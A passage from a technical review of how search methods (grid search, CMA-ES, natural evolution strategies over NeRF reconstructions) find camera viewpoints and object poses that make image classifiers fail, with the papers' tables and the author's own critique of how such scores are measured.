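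An evolution strategy renders images with a small population of settings, keeps the settings on which the model performs worst, and samples the next population near them. It uses only the ranking of the scores, so it needs no gradients and can handle jumps in the loss.

| Method | Needs from the model | Images per step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Answers | 1 | Misses small failing regions |
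| Grid search | Answers | The whole grid | Cost multiplies with each parameter |
| Finite differences | Probabilities | 2 per parameter | Stops at local optima and on flat ground |
| Differentiable renderer | Internal weights | 1, plus a backward pass | The same, plus approximate gradients |
| Evolution strategy | A ranking by probability | One population, often 10 to 20 | Can settle on a local optimum too early |

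Direct comparisons tend to favour the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES). *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) searched over four parameters of an optical camera attack that makes a network misjudge distances. CMA-ES needed 100 evaluations to match what two other population methods achieved with 360 and 440. A gradient-type method had a weaker effect even with 450. *Recovering Black-Box Point Cloud Models from Pose Shifts via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) also reports that, in a search over the poses of 3D point clouds, CMA-ES needed the fewest queries of the global gradient-free methods tested. These are small comparisons on different tasks, and both papers use CMA-ES as their own method.

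*Adversarial Robustness in Discontinuous Spaces via Alternating Sampling Descent* (Venkatesh, 2023) alternates between evolutionary sampling and local gradient steps. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to earlier results and uses it to choose the next trial. This suits searches where only a few trials are practical, for example because a robot has to carry out a task under a changed spotlight in each one.

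### Grid search and gradients on rotated photographs

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, compared search methods on a problem small enough to search with a full grid. They rotated ordinary flat images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about 10% of their size in each direction. Their grid over these three parameters had 775 combinations (31 angles, 5 horizontal shifts and 5 vertical shifts). They also tried taking the worst of 10 random changes, and a gradient method that started from a random change and took 200 steps. The table gives the accuracy of standard networks on handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (using a ResNet-50).

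| Change to each image | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random change | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient method, 200 steps | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of 10 random changes | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Worst on the grid of 775 | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 gradient steps lowered accuracy no more than a single random change did. Since the gradient method started from a random change, its steps seem to have had almost no further effect. Using this method alone would have led to an estimate of 63% for the ImageNet network's worst-case accuracy, when the true figure was at most 31%.

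Engstrom and colleagues explain the failure by plotting the loss against angle and shift. The plots have many low peaks, and those for MNIST also have large flat areas, so a method that climbs from one starting point usually stops well below the highest peak. The angles at which the model misclassifies an image are also scattered, with correct answers in between. In searches for pixel noise, by contrast, different starting points tend to lead to peaks of about the same height, so gradients work well there.

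The comparison is somewhat unfair to the gradient method, which had only one starting point per image. Running it from ten random starting points would have done at least about as much damage as the worst of ten random changes. But ten runs would take 2,000 steps, so the grid would still take less computation and be more thorough. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) confirms that a grid finds the most damaging rotations and shifts.

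Turning a photograph can push parts of it out of the frame, but these lost edges are not the main cause of the errors. When Engstrom and colleagues added a black border wide enough to keep the whole picture visible, accuracy on the ImageNet grid was even lower, at 15.4%.

They also used the search during training, drawing ten random changes for each training image and training on the one with the highest loss. This raised accuracy on the ImageNet grid from 31.4% to 52.8% and left accuracy on unchanged photographs at 76%. Training on random changes without picking the worst reached only 32.9% on the grid and lowered accuracy on unchanged photographs to 66.0%. Combining worst-of-10 training with a majority vote over several random changes of each test image raised grid accuracy to 56%.

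### Random poses of 30 objects

Rotating a flat image never shows a new side of the object. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) searched the poses of 3D objects instead. They bought about 100 3D models and kept the 30 best, including 20 vehicles and 10 other objects found near roads, such as a traffic light and a park bench. Their main network, the ImageNet classifier Inception-v3, correctly classified 83.2% of renders from 36 ordinary viewpoints per object.

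"Strike (with) a Pose" placed each object in front of a plain grey background and varied six pose parameters, three for rotation and three for position, including distance from the camera. Any rotation was allowed, and only the object's centre had to stay in view. For every object, the paper tested a million random poses under each of three levels of lighting. The median share of poses that Inception-v3 classified correctly was 3.09%, the source of the paper's best-known claim, that networks misclassify 97% of an object's pose space.

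This 97% is an average error rate over poses drawn from a fixed uniform distribution, not the result of an adversarial search, so it belongs with the average scores in the earlier sections. It is the median over objects whose accuracy ranged from 0.29% for a jeep to 49.88% for an umbrella. The mean of the 30 published accuracies is 7.1%, so the network misclassified about 93% of the sampled images.

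The average score depends on the distribution of poses. The poses that Inception-v3 recognised were concentrated near the camera and around a few angles, so a narrower range of distances would have raised the score. But distance cannot explain most of the errors. When Alcorn and colleagues sampled three footballs in the same way, the network misclassified only 4 or 5% of the images. A football looks much the same from every side, so the main difficulty is probably the unfamiliar sides of jeeps and buses.

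A second experiment started from 100 correctly classified poses of each object and changed one parameter at a time to 100 random values. The median failure rates were 83% for pitch, 81% for roll, 81% for distance and 69% for yaw, but only 49% for vertical shifts and 42% for horizontal shifts. The smallest change that caused an error was typically 8 degrees of pitch, 9 of roll or 10 of yaw. The true minimums are probably smaller, since 100 random angles on a full circle are 3.6 degrees apart on average.

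### What the targeted searches add

Besides random sampling, Alcorn and colleagues ran searches that tried to make Inception-v3 give a chosen wrong answer. For each object, the targets were the 50 most common wrong answers in the random sample. Each search started from the best of 300 random poses, spread over 30 distances, and ran for 100 steps.

| Search | Trials that reached the target (median) | Target probability (median) |
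|---|---|---|
| Random, at promising distances | 78% | 0.29 |
| Finite differences | 92% | 0.41 |
| Differentiable renderer | 32% | 0.22 |

Finite differences did best, but it used more images than random search for the same number of steps. Alcorn and colleagues described each angle by its sine and cosine so that 359 degrees and 1 degree would be treated as close together, which made nine numbers in all. Finite differences therefore needed 18 images per step, or 1,800 per trial, while random search used about 100. Some of the 14-point advantage may come from the extra images. However, the choice of targets favoured random search, because random sampling had already found every one of them.

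The differentiable renderer did worst because its gradients were noisy. Alcorn and colleagues warn that its result is not directly comparable, since the lighting and the detail of the 3D models differed slightly. They also had to split each movement into 50 successive rotations to get reasonable results. Still, the outcome is consistent with the flat rotations, where exact gradients did not help much either.

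### Transfer and retraining

Poses that fooled Inception-v3 also fooled AlexNet and ResNet-50 in most cases. Alcorn and colleagues collected a fixed set of 1,350 random poses per object on which Inception-v3 was wrong with at least 90% confidence. AlexNet misclassified a median of 99.9% of these images and ResNet-50 a median of 99.4%.

The AlexNet figure is much less impressive given how often the network fails on random poses. In the same paper's retraining experiment, the original AlexNet misclassified a median of 99.67% of random poses of these objects. It would therefore have failed on nearly any set of random poses, whether or not Inception-v3 had failed on them first. The networks also usually gave different wrong labels. AlexNet gave the same label as Inception-v3 in 10.1% of cases, and ResNet-50 gave the same label as Inception-v3 in 27.7%.

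The result for YOLOv3, an object detector trained on different images, is better evidence of shared weaknesses because it includes a comparison with poses that Inception-v3 classified correctly. YOLOv3 was right on 81.0% of those poses, but on only 24.5% of the poses that Inception-v3 misclassified. The test used 13 objects that YOLOv3 detected well in ordinary poses.

In the retraining experiment, Alcorn and colleagues trained AlexNet on ImageNet's 1,000 classes plus 30 new ones, each containing the misclassified poses of one object. The table gives the median share of random poses that the network misclassified.

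| Test objects | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| The 30 objects used in training | 99.67% | 6.7% |
| 7 new objects from the same categories | 99.81% | 89.2% |

The network learned the 30 objects but hardly anything about rotated vehicles in general. It may not even have learned the 30 objects' shapes very well. Alcorn and colleagues point out that it could have used the grey background to tell the new classes from the old ones, and then needed only enough detail to tell the 30 objects apart. They suspected that many more 3D objects would help, but could not test this because no large, high-quality collection was available.

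### CMA-Search: errors near familiar views

A school bus on its roof is unlike nearly all the buses in ImageNet, so these failures may occur only because the views are unfamiliar. Madan and colleagues' method, CMA-Search, rules out that explanation by searching only within the training distribution. Their peer-reviewed version appeared later (Madan, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025, *In-Distribution Adversarial Attacks on Object Recognition Models Using Gradient-Free Search*).

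Madan and colleagues' half a million training images show 40 objects in each of 11 categories from ShapeNet, a library of 3D models, with about 1,000 camera and lighting settings per object. Ten numbers describe the camera: three for its position, three for the point it looks at, three for which way is up, and one for the width of its view. Each scene also has one to four lights, with 11 numbers per light. The settings for training and test images were drawn from the same distributions.

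The search starts from the camera setting of a correctly classified image. It describes its current guesses by a normal distribution with mean μ, step size σ and covariance matrix C. One can picture this as a cloud of settings, where μ is the centre, σ the overall size and C the shape. Each generation of CMA-ES then has four steps:

1. Draw a population of candidates from the cloud, which is round at first because C starts as the identity matrix.
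2. Render and classify them all, and stop if any answer is wrong.
3. Rank the candidates by the probability that the network gives to the correct category, with the lowest first.
4. Move the centre towards the best-ranked candidates and stretch the cloud in the directions that led to them.

In simplified form, step 4 is

μ_new = Σ wᵢ xᵢ,

C_new = (1 − a) C + a Σ wᵢ yᵢ yᵢᵀ, with yᵢ = (xᵢ − μ) / σ.

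Here xᵢ is the i-th best candidate, the weights wᵢ add up to 1 and are largest for the best candidates, and a sets how quickly the shape changes. Suppose the candidates that most confuse the network all lie to the left and right of the old centre. The products yᵢyᵢᵀ then increase the sideways spread, so the next generation is spread further sideways than up and down. The full algorithm also adjusts σ. Madan and colleagues ended unsuccessful searches after 15 generations.

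Gradient descent through a differentiable renderer was poor at finding errors in a space with so few parameters, and CMA-Search did much better. The attack rate is the share of correctly classified images for which the search finds an error nearby. The average change is the distance in camera parameters between the starting image and the error, as a percentage of the parameters' range.

| Network | Average accuracy | Attack rate, camera | Average camera change | Attack rate, lights | Ceiling on local worst-case accuracy |
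|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 75% | 71% | 1.83% | 42% | 22% |
| ResNet18, pretrained | 76% | 58% | 1.79% | 36% | 32% |
| Anti-Aliased Network | 82% | 45% | 2.32% | 40% | 45% |
| Truly Shift Invariant Network | 80% | 53% | 2.22% | 25% | 38% |
| ViT | 58% | 85% | 1.34% | 65% | 9% |
| DeiT | 63% | 85% | 1.27% | 51% | 9% |
| DeiT, distilled | 64% | 86% | 1.22% | 55% | 9% |

The last three networks are transformers, and two of the others are designed to be less sensitive to two-dimensional shifts of the image. A change of 1.83% is very small. If the range is the 16-unit diameter of the camera's sphere and only the camera's position changes, it amounts to about 0.3 units, or 4 degrees for an object 4 units away.

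Attack rates are closely tied to average accuracy. Among the four convolutional networks, the lower the accuracy, the higher the attack rate, and the three transformers have both the lowest accuracy and the highest attack rates. A network that makes more errors overall will usually have one closer to any given starting point. These results therefore don't establish that transformers are inherently more fragile, because these three had learned the task less well.

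### A ceiling of 22%

The final column of the table does not appear in the paper. It comes from multiplying the share of images that a network gets right by the share of those that survive the search. For ResNet18, this is

0.75 × (1 − 0.71) = 0.2175, or about 22%.

ResNet18's local worst-case accuracy is at most about 22%, if that term means the share of random images on which the network is right and stays right at every nearby camera setting. The true figure could be lower because the search may have missed errors near some of the images where it found none.

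The calculation makes three assumptions:

- The starting images are typical of those that the network gets right. The 75% applies to objects used in training. On new objects ResNet18's accuracy was 70%, which would lower the ceiling to 20%.
- The attack rate is accurate. It comes from 20 images at a time, repeated 10 times. With 200 different images, its standard error is about 3 points, and the ceiling's is about 2.4. If the repeats reused the same 20 images, these errors would be about three times as large.
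- "Nearby" means wherever the search happened to go. Madan and colleagues report the distance to each error but set no limit on it, beyond staying inside the training distribution. A strict version would fix a radius first and count only errors within it.

Local worst-case accuracy is also a less demanding test than worst-case accuracy over the full range of cameras. ResNet18 gets a quarter of random views wrong, so unless those errors are confined to a few objects, nearly every object has a failing view that random sampling would find quickly. CMA-Search also shows that a failing view usually lies within a few degrees of one the network gets right.

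### No clear pattern in the errors

Madan and colleagues plotted the camera settings of misclassified images and found no clear, strong pattern. Errors occurred throughout the range of camera positions, including views that people find easy, and were not noticeably more common when the camera was upside down. But in MAPS, camera distance and elevation were strongly related to failure in all 20 networks, and the poses that Inception-v3 recognised were concentrated at certain angles. Training probably explains the difference, since ImageNet contains few views from extreme elevations, while Madan and colleagues trained their networks equally on views from all sides.

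However, their evidence is visual, and each plot shows only one part of the camera setting. The plots could look patternless even if errors occurred mainly when, for example, a high camera was combined with a narrow view. A regression like the one used for MAPS, with terms for combinations of parameters, would be a better test.

The experiment has other limits. It used only 11 categories of object. The objects had a uniform material and stood on a constant background, so the networks could not use surface patterns or the usual surroundings. Average accuracy was between 58% and 82%, well below what good classifiers reach on ordinary photographs. A network that was right on 98% of random views might make far fewer errors close to any given view.

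### Are the errors due to class boundaries?

Madan and colleagues compare two explanations for why a network trained on hundreds of thousands of similar images fails on views so close to ones it classifies correctly. The learned function may be too irregular, with narrow spikes of error all over the space, or it may be smooth but put the boundary between two classes in slightly the wrong place. In a space with many dimensions, most points lie close to a boundary, so a small misplacement can create an error near almost every point.

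They tested these explanations on artificial data with no images. Each example is a list of N numbers, all between −10 and 10 for one class and between 20 and 40 for the other. Checking whether the first number exceeds 15 separates the classes perfectly. Networks trained on these lists classified more than 99% of new examples correctly, but until the training set became very large, CMA-Search found a misclassified example near almost every correctly classified one.

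An example shows how both can be true. Suppose N = 100 and a network has learned to choose the second class whenever the average of the 100 numbers exceeds 8. For random examples of the first class, this average has a standard deviation of about 0.58, so it practically never reaches 8. But a list in which every number is 9 also belongs to the first class, and the network misclassifies it. Random testing would not reveal errors like this, and training on random examples would not correct them.

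Three results on the artificial data bear on the explanation:

- Around the errors they plotted, Madan and colleagues found one continuous region of error next to the class boundary, not scattered spikes.
- Going from 20 to 100 dimensions raised the number of training examples needed for robustness almost a hundredfold. With 500 dimensions, 10 million examples were not enough.
- Adding 20,000 of the errors found by the search to 100,000 training examples and retraining left the attack rate at 100%.

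This is good evidence that misplaced boundaries cause the errors in the artificial data. The retraining result is limited, because the errors came from the old network and the new network could make different ones. Engstrom and colleagues had more success with rotations in the image plane by picking new hard examples throughout training.

A fourth result shows that the position of the true boundary cannot be the whole explanation. Madan and colleagues took a robust network, trained on 100,000 examples in 20 dimensions, and trained new versions of it, changing one thing each time. The attack rate stayed low with new training data (8%) or a new order of training steps (22%), but rose to 99% with new random starting weights. The true boundary was the same each time, so the starting weights must also affect what a network does in parts of the space where it has few examples.

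The argument is weakest where it moves from artificial data to pictures. In the artificial data, changing the numbers enough turns one class into the other, but moving a camera never turns a chair into a table, so the space of camera settings around a chair contains no true class boundary. Any such boundary must lie in the space of images, where some views of a chair may look much like views of a table. Madan and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between object categories is hard to define and that they could not repeat their plots for images. Their results show that errors are common near familiar views but do not establish the cause.

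### How the search budget changes the score

A search score always depends on how long the search ran. For random search, the calculation for the kettle extends to any set of objects. If a model fails on object o at a share p(o) of settings, the expected score after k tries is

E[ (1 − p(o))^k ].

At k = 1 this score is average accuracy, and as k grows it approaches worst-case accuracy. The scattered model from the previous section, which fails on every object at 10% of viewpoints, scores 90% at k = 1, 35% at k = 10 and 0.5% at k = 50. The concentrated model, which fails at every viewpoint on 10% of objects, scores 90% for any k.

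The ImageNet results of Engstrom and colleagues can be read the same way. Accuracy was 63.4% with one random change, 47.8% with the worst of 10 and 31.4% with the worst of the 775 in the grid. If all photographs had been equally likely to fail, only about 1% would have got through ten tries without an error, so the network's errors are quite concentrated on particular photographs. But accuracy falls another 16 points between 10 tries and 775, which means that many photographs fail only at a small share of settings.

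A search over three parameters can be nearly exhaustive. In *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, a finer grid of 7,500 rotations and shifts lowered accuracy only slightly. With nine or ten parameters, it is much harder to know whether a search has missed something. MAPS gives a rough idea of how much a single run can miss. Galella and colleagues used CMA-ES to check that a transformer could recognise their objects, and the median search took only 7 generations. One run was enough for 2,159 objects, but repeated runs raised the total to 2,605, so a single run would have missed 17% of the objects that the transformer could recognise.

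If CMA-Search missed the same share of existing errors, ResNet18's true attack rate would be about 86% instead of 71%, and the ceiling of 22% would fall to about 11%. The two searches differ too much for these figures to be estimates, but they show how sensitive the score is to missed errors.

Widening the allowed range can lower the worst-case score much more than the average. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) measured both average and worst-case scores over the same small shifts of a photograph, like those from a slight turn of the camera. They counted how often a model's answer stayed the same, whether or not it was correct.

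| Largest shift | 1 pixel | 3 pixels | 5 pixels | 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, random shift | 97.6% | 96.7% | 96.2% | 95.9% |
| DINOv2, worst shift | 93.5% | 88.5% | 86.3% | 84.2% |
| open-CLIP, random shift | 94.4% | 92.5% | 91.5% | 90.5% |
| open-CLIP, worst shift | 85.4% | 74.6% | 69.4% | 65.3% |

Going from 1 pixel to 9 lowers open-CLIP's average score by 4 points but its worst-case score by 20. Two worst-case scores are therefore comparable only if the range and the budget are the same.

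An attack rate also needs a baseline, because some models change their answers even when no search has chosen the image change. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, applied the same one-pixel change to every image. When they shrank each photograph and placed it in a black frame, moving it by one pixel changed the top prediction of some networks almost 30% of the time. With ordinary crops, the rate was between 5 and 14%. A suitable baseline for CMA-Search would be the error rate after random camera changes of the same size as those found by the search.

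Researchers can make such results easier to interpret by stating the search budget in images instead of steps, since a step of finite differences may require 18 images and a step of random search only one. A plot of the share of objects with a known failure against the number of images is even better. If the curve is still rising when the budget runs out, a longer search would probably have found more failures.

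## Searching viewpoints of real objects through learned 3D reconstructions

The searches over poses and cameras in the previous section all needed a hand-built 3D model. Good ones are scarce. Alcorn and colleagues bought about 100 and kept only 30. A bought model of a school bus also matches no particular bus, so nobody can check a failure by photographing the same bus from the same viewpoint. In *ViewFool*, Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022) avoid both problems by reconstructing the object from photographs. They search camera positions around the reconstruction and, in a small test, film the physical object from the positions they found.

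### How a NeRF turns photographs into a renderer

A neural radiance field (NeRF) is a network fitted to photographs of one object or scene. It takes a point in space and a viewing direction, and outputs a colour c and a density τ. The density is near zero in empty air and high where there is something solid. The colour depends on the viewing direction because a shiny surface changes colour as the viewer moves.

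To work out the colour of one pixel, the renderer follows a ray from the camera through that pixel and runs the network at a series of points along it. The pixel's colour is

Σ Tᵢ αᵢ cᵢ, with αᵢ = 1 − exp(−τᵢδᵢ) and Tᵢ = exp(−Σ τⱼδⱼ), summing over the points j in front of i.

Here δᵢ is the distance to the next point, αᵢ is the opacity of point i, and Tᵢ is the share of light that gets past everything in front of it. Suppose a ray crosses empty air, then a thin red layer with τδ = 1, then a dense blue one with τδ = 3. The air adds nothing. The red layer has an opacity of 0.63 and nothing in front blocks it, so its weight is also 0.63. The blue layer has an opacity of 0.95, but only 37% of the light gets past the red, so its weight is 0.35. The remaining 2% of the ray's colour comes from whatever lies behind.

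Fitting a NeRF requires photographs with known camera positions. The fitting program renders the same views, compares them with the photographs pixel by pixel, and adjusts the network to reduce the squared error. For phone pictures, Dong and colleagues estimated the camera positions with the program COLMAP. The fitted NeRF can render viewpoints that nobody photographed, so it can serve as the renderer R in a search. It is less flexible than a hand-made model because the lighting and background stay as they were in the photographs.

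Most of their experiments used 100 synthetic objects, each reconstructed from 100 images. Reconstruction quality ranged from 24.3 decibels for a typewriter keyboard to 43.3 for a letter opener, which corresponds to typical pixel errors of about 6% and 0.7% of the brightness range. Any blank background probably makes the reconstructions look better than they are, since blank pixels are easy to reproduce. The images came only from the upper hemisphere, so the network had little information about an object's underside.

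### Searching for a region instead of a point

ViewFool varies six parameters, all describing the camera. The three rotation angles range from −180 to 180 degrees, −30 to 30 degrees and 20 to 160 degrees. The camera starts 4 units from the object and can shift by up to 1 unit along one axis and 0.5 along each of the other two. Dong and colleagues set these bounds to keep the objects recognisable to people.

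CMA-Search and similar methods look for a single failing setting. ViewFool looks for a distribution p(v) from which most draws fail, by maximising

E[ L(f(R(v)), y) ] + λ H(p), with v drawn from p.

L is the loss of the classifier f when the correct label is y, and H is the entropy, which is larger for more spread-out distributions. Without the entropy term, the best p would put all its weight on the viewpoint with the highest loss, because the mean loss over several viewpoints can't exceed the highest. The number λ sets how much spread counts relative to loss.

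ViewFool keeps every draw inside the bounds by drawing a number u from a normal distribution for each parameter and setting v = a·tanh(u) + b. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. For the third angle, a is 70 degrees and b is 90, so u = 0 gives 90 degrees, u = 1 gives about 143, and no u can give more than 160. The search adjusts twelve numbers, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each of the six parameters. Because the parameters vary independently, p cannot represent a failure that needs, say, a high camera only when the camera is also close, whereas the covariance matrix in CMA-ES can represent such a dependence.

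The search looks for a region of viewpoints because a person holding a phone cannot match six numbers exactly, so a failure that covers only a degree or two would be almost impossible to photograph. A region also gives some protection against flaws in the reconstruction. A small rendering error might cause the classifier's mistake at one exact viewpoint, but it is unlikely to do so throughout a wide region. Dong and colleagues add that the entropy term helps the search escape poor local peaks.

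### Estimating the gradient from queries

A NeRF is differentiable, so in principle the chain rule gives the slope of the loss for every camera parameter. In practice, an image of 400 by 400 pixels with 128 points per ray requires about 20 million network evaluations, and storing what the derivatives need takes more than 300 gigabytes of graphics memory. Dong and colleagues therefore use natural evolution strategies, which estimate the slope from the losses of sampled images. At each step, the search draws 50 random vectors ε, renders the object at u = μ + σε, and runs the classifier on the images. Leaving out the entropy term, whose slope needs no rendering, the updates are

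change in μ ∝ mean of L·σε,

change in σ ∝ mean of L·σ(ε² − 1)/2.

For example, suppose one parameter has σ = 0.5 and we draw two samples. The images at ε = +1 and ε = −1 have losses of 3 and 1. The first formula averages 1.5 and −0.5 to get 0.5, so μ moves towards the side with the higher loss. The second formula widens the distribution when samples far from the centre have the higher losses, and narrows it when samples near the centre do.

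The method needs only the classifier's output probabilities. It runs for 100 steps and uses 5,000 images per object. On one graphics processor, fitting the NeRF took about 6.5 hours per object and the search took another 4.5. All the experiments together took about 500 processor-days, so Dong and colleagues ran each of them only once.

### What the entropy term changes

The table shows results for ResNet-50 with different values of λ. The centre is the viewpoint obtained by setting u to its mean μ.

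| λ | Images drawn from p misclassified | Objects misclassified at the centre | Spread of the first angle (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0% | 96% | 4.6° |
| 0.001 | 90.6% | 98% | 15.7° |
| 0.01 | 88.8% | 98% | 21.6° |
| 1 | 77.0% | 92% | 23.9° |

Raising λ from 0 to 0.01 makes the region almost five times as wide in the first angle and lowers success by only 3 points. The failures evidently fill wide regions, which a person with a phone has a fair chance of hitting.

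Dong and colleagues also compared the NeRF's image at the centre with what they call the real image. This must be a view of the original 3D model, not a photograph, because these 100 objects are synthetic. With the entropy term (λ = 0.01), success against ResNet-50 fell from 98% on the NeRF's images to 91% on the original objects, so at least seven of the failures occurred only in the reconstructions. Without the term (λ = 0), success fell from 96% to 87%. For ViT-B/16, a transformer, it fell from 92% to 88% with the term and from 91% to 77% without it. The drop for ResNet-50 was only two objects in a hundred smaller with the term, so the evidence that entropy protects against reconstruction errors comes mainly from the transformer.

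A further simulation moved the camera away from the centre at random, by between 1% and 10% of each parameter's range. At 10%, the first angle changed by up to 36 degrees. The viewpoints found with λ = 0.01 were more robust to these movements than those found with λ = 0.

### Filming eight real objects

For the physical test, Dong and colleagues photographed each of eight objects 100 times with a phone, placing white paper underneath to simplify the background. They fitted a NeRF to each object, ran ViewFool against ResNet-50, and then filmed the object from around the viewpoint at the centre of the resulting distribution. The success rate is the share of 100 video frames that ResNet-50 misclassified.

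| Object | Frames misclassified |
|---|---|
| Warplane, first | 100% |
| Warplane, second | 81% |
| Pineapple | 95% |
| School bus | 100% |
| Keyboard | 100% |
| Shoe | 100% |
| Orange | 0% |
| French loaf | 99% |

The network failed in most frames for seven of the eight objects. The exception was the orange, as one would expect, because it looks the same from nearly every side, like the footballs in Alcorn and colleagues' test. ResNet-50 mislabelled the school bus as "harmonica" with 99.6% confidence in the NeRF's image, and made the same mistake with 39% to 69% confidence in the four frames of the physical object shown in the paper.

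Neighbouring frames of one video are nearly identical, so the eight hundred frames are effectively a sample of eight objects. With seven successes out of eight, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 47% to almost 100%.

The test also has no control. Filming each object from one randomly chosen viewpoint as well would have shown how much the search contributed. On the synthetic objects, ResNet-50 misclassified 54% of images from random viewpoints within the same bounds. If the physical objects were equally hard, and each video around a random viewpoint succeeded or failed as a whole, at least seven out of eight would succeed by chance about 6% of the time. The test does establish that failures found in a NeRF can persist when the real object is filmed, which no search on bought 3D models could show.

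Dong and colleagues repeated the procedure for a chair, a keyboard, a street sign and a traffic light, this time without the white paper. They report success on all four, but give example pictures instead of rates. They also ran ViewFool on ten objects from Objectron, a collection of videos of everyday things, and found a failing viewpoint for every one. They could not check these results because they had no access to the objects in the videos.

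### GMVFool and losses with several peaks

ViewFool's distribution has a single centre, but an object may have several unrelated viewpoints that cause errors. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, plotted ResNet-50's loss against two of the camera angles and found several separate peaks. Suppose a classifier misidentifies a kettle at angles near 60 and 240 degrees but is right in between. A single normal distribution can cover one of these ranges and miss the other, or it can stretch over both, with its centre at 150 degrees, where the classifier is right.

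GMVFool replaces the single normal distribution with a mixture of K of them:

p(u) = Σ ωₖ N(μₖ, σₖ²).

The search draws a viewpoint by picking component k with probability ωₖ and then drawing u from that component. It adjusts the weights as well as the means and standard deviations, using the same kind of estimated gradient. If an object has fewer failing regions than there are components, some components overlap or lose most of their weight.

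Using more components produced more varied failures with little loss in success rate. Against ResNet-50, GMVFool's success rate was 92.1% with one component, 89.2% with three and 91.6% with five, while the entropy rose from −10.2 to −3.8 and then −0.7. Against Swin-B, the success rate fell from 74.0% with one component to 70.2% with five.

Ruan and colleagues find that entropy rises by 6.4 when the mixture goes from one component to three, and they take this as a sign that it captures more diverse viewpoints. But replacing one component with three of the same width can add at most ln 3, or about 1.1, so most of the rise must come from wider components or from a difference in how they computed the entropy. Their plots do show several peaks, so the mixture does part of what they intended, though the entropy figures alone don't establish how much.

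They also found that the loss peaks at similar viewpoints for different objects of one category, with four sofas as the example. Web photographs probably show most sofas from the same few directions, which would explain why a network trained on such photographs fails at similar viewpoints for each sofa.

### Faster reconstructions

Ruan and colleagues report that ViewFool needed 8 hours to find a distribution for one object and GMVFool 3 minutes, a 160-fold improvement. The speedup probably comes from GMVFool's renderer, a much faster kind of NeRF called Instant-NGP, rather than from its use of a mixture. When they used GMVFool to prepare training images, its first round took 50 steps of 100 images, the same 5,000 as ViewFool. Their comparison of the two methods as sources of training images is fairer, because they gave ViewFool the same fast renderer.

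Gaussian splatting, a newer kind of reconstruction, represents a scene by many coloured, semi-transparent blobs. *3D Gaussian Splatting Driven Multi-View Robust Physical Adversarial Camouflage Generation* describes it as quick and precise even with few photographs, and photorealistic when rendered. These properties would suit a viewpoint search, but the paper uses the method to design a camouflage pattern for the object, so it changes the object as well as the viewpoint.

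Other attacks with Gaussian splatting also alter what the camera sees. *3D Gaussian Splat Vulnerabilities* (Hull, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes CLOAK, which hides misleading textures that appear only from chosen viewpoints. This works because a blob's colour can depend on the viewing direction. The paper also describes DAGGER, which adjusts the blobs directly to deceive an object detector. *ComplicitSplat* (2025) also concerns camouflage built into splats. These attacks don't measure how often a vision model fails on an unaltered object as the camera moves, but they are a reason to be careful with other people's reconstructions. A search on a tampered reconstruction of a car could find failures that don't occur with the real car, which is another reason to photograph the object again.

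### Random viewpoints and searched viewpoints

Ruan and colleagues provide the clearest comparison between random and searched viewpoints, using four networks. The last column is not in their paper.

| Network | Misclassified, random viewpoints | Misclassified, ViewFool's distributions | Ceiling on worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 79.2% | 95.6% | 4.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 64.1% | 91.5% | 8.5% |
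| DeiT-B | 32.3% | 80.4% | 19.6% |
| Swin-B | 19.9% | 73.9% | 26.1% |

Swin-B is right on four out of five random viewpoints, but on only about a quarter of those that ViewFool found. The search lowers its accuracy by 54 points, compared with 27 for ResNet-50 and 16 for EfficientNet-B0, whose accuracy on random viewpoints was already low. The four networks rank in the same order on both sets of viewpoints, so random viewpoints did identify the better network. But they made Swin-B look fairly robust, which was very misleading.

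The attack success rate here is the share of images drawn from the found distributions that the network gets wrong, averaged over objects. The share of objects with a failing viewpoint is at least as high, because only objects with a misclassified image add to the average, and each contributes at most 100%. Worst-case accuracy is therefore at most 100% minus the success rate. The table lists these ceilings, which apply to the reconstructed objects and to V as ViewFool's bounds define it.

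The papers call their test of random viewpoints "random search", but it involves no search. Dong and colleagues state that they averaged over 100 random viewpoints per object and did not select the best one, and the later paper reports the same measure. A proper random search would count an object as a failure if the network misclassified any of its 100 images. For Swin-B, that figure could be anything from 19.9%, if all the errors fell on the same objects, to 100%, if every object had a few. The comparison shows that ViewFool finds regions full of failures, but not that it finds failures on objects for which 100 random tries would find none. ViewFool also used 5,000 images per object.

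Another measure uses one image per object, taken from the viewpoint at the centre of the distribution. Dong and colleagues call this the optimal adversarial viewpoint, but some other image among the 5,000 may well have had a higher loss. All these rates also include objects that the classifier would have got wrong without any search. ResNet-50 misclassified about 19% of the images used to fit the NeRFs.

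Dong and colleagues ran two further tests that help interpret the 98% success at the centre. In the first, they fixed two of the three angles, so that the search could only rotate the picture in its own plane, shift it and zoom. Success was still 85%, so most of the objects had failures that did not depend on showing a new side. In the second, they varied only the three angles, over different ranges. A quarter of the full range gave 79% success, half gave 91% and the full range gave 96%. ResNet-50 failed on most of the objects even when the camera could turn by no more than 45 degrees to either side.

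### ImageNet-V and ImageNet-V+

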